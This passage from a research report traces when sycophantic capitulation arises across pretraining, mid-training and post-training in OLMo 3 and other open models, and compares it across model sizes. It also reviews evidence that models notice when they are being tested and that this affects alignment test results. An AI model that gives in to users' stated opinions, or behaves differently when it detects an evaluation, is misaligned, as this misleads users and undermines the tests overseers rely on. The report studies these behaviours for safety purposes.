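The persona study traces traits to pretraining, while Huang and Cai trace a released model's particular weaknesses to post-training. Both can be right, because adding a vector pushes the model in the same direction on every question, which can raise the average without determining which questions change most.

Huang and Cai's steering experiments support this. Pushing a model's activations along a direction related to giving in changed how often the model gave in, but did not make its item map resemble the released Think model's. Removing such a direction left the map almost unchanged.

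Sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B probably developed in this order. The model had a usable direction for sycophancy early in pretraining, and before mid-training it deferred to opinions stated with a question. It began to abandon planted answers much more readily when mid-training started, and the final pattern of which questions it gives in on formed during fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Reducing the average tendency early in training might therefore help, but developers would still have to test the finished assistant to find those questions.

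### What is known about size

Huang and Cai's factual questions, a set of 240 true or false claims, allow a rough comparison of model sizes. The table shows capitulation before and after post-training, measured with plain speaker labels.

| Assistant | Smaller size: base → released | Larger size: base → released |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Instruct (7B, 32B) | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| OLMo 3 Think (7B, 32B) | 0.39 → 0.68 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
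| Tülu 3 (8B, 70B) | 0.06 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.13 |
| Meta Instruct (8B, 70B) | 0.06 → 0.22 | 0.20 → 0.09 |
| Hermes 3 (8B, 70B) | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0.16 |

Post-training raised capitulation in all the smaller models and lowered it in all the larger ones. In the normal chat format, capitulation still rose in every smaller model, but among the larger ones it rose slightly in two and did not change in a third. The five rows involve only two base models at each size, so they are not five independent tests.

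A possible reason is that larger assistants rely more on their own judgement. Across the released OLMo 2 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the weight of the model's own verdict in its second answer rose from −0.13 to 0.68. The base models showed no such trend. This suggests that size affects how a model responds to post-training, though the larger models may also have been trained on different data or for longer.

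The evidence on persona vectors comes from one 7B and one 8B model, so it can't show how size affects them. After fine-tuning, the 7B and 32B OLMo 3 models commented on being tested about equally often, and the 32B model did so clearly more often only in the released versions. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an internal measure of awareness increases with size, but it compared finished models, so it can't show when the difference arises.

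A trend in one measure of evaluation awareness may not hold for another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of testing for it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A larger model could therefore distinguish tests from ordinary use more clearly internally without mentioning tests more often or behaving differently in them.

The question matters most for models whose checkpoints outsiders can't examine. According to OpenAI, current models' awareness of being tested has already influenced their results on behavioural alignment tests. The open checkpoints can suggest which training stages to investigate in those models, but Bharadwaj and Kirk warn that OLMo's training differs considerably from that of current frontier models.
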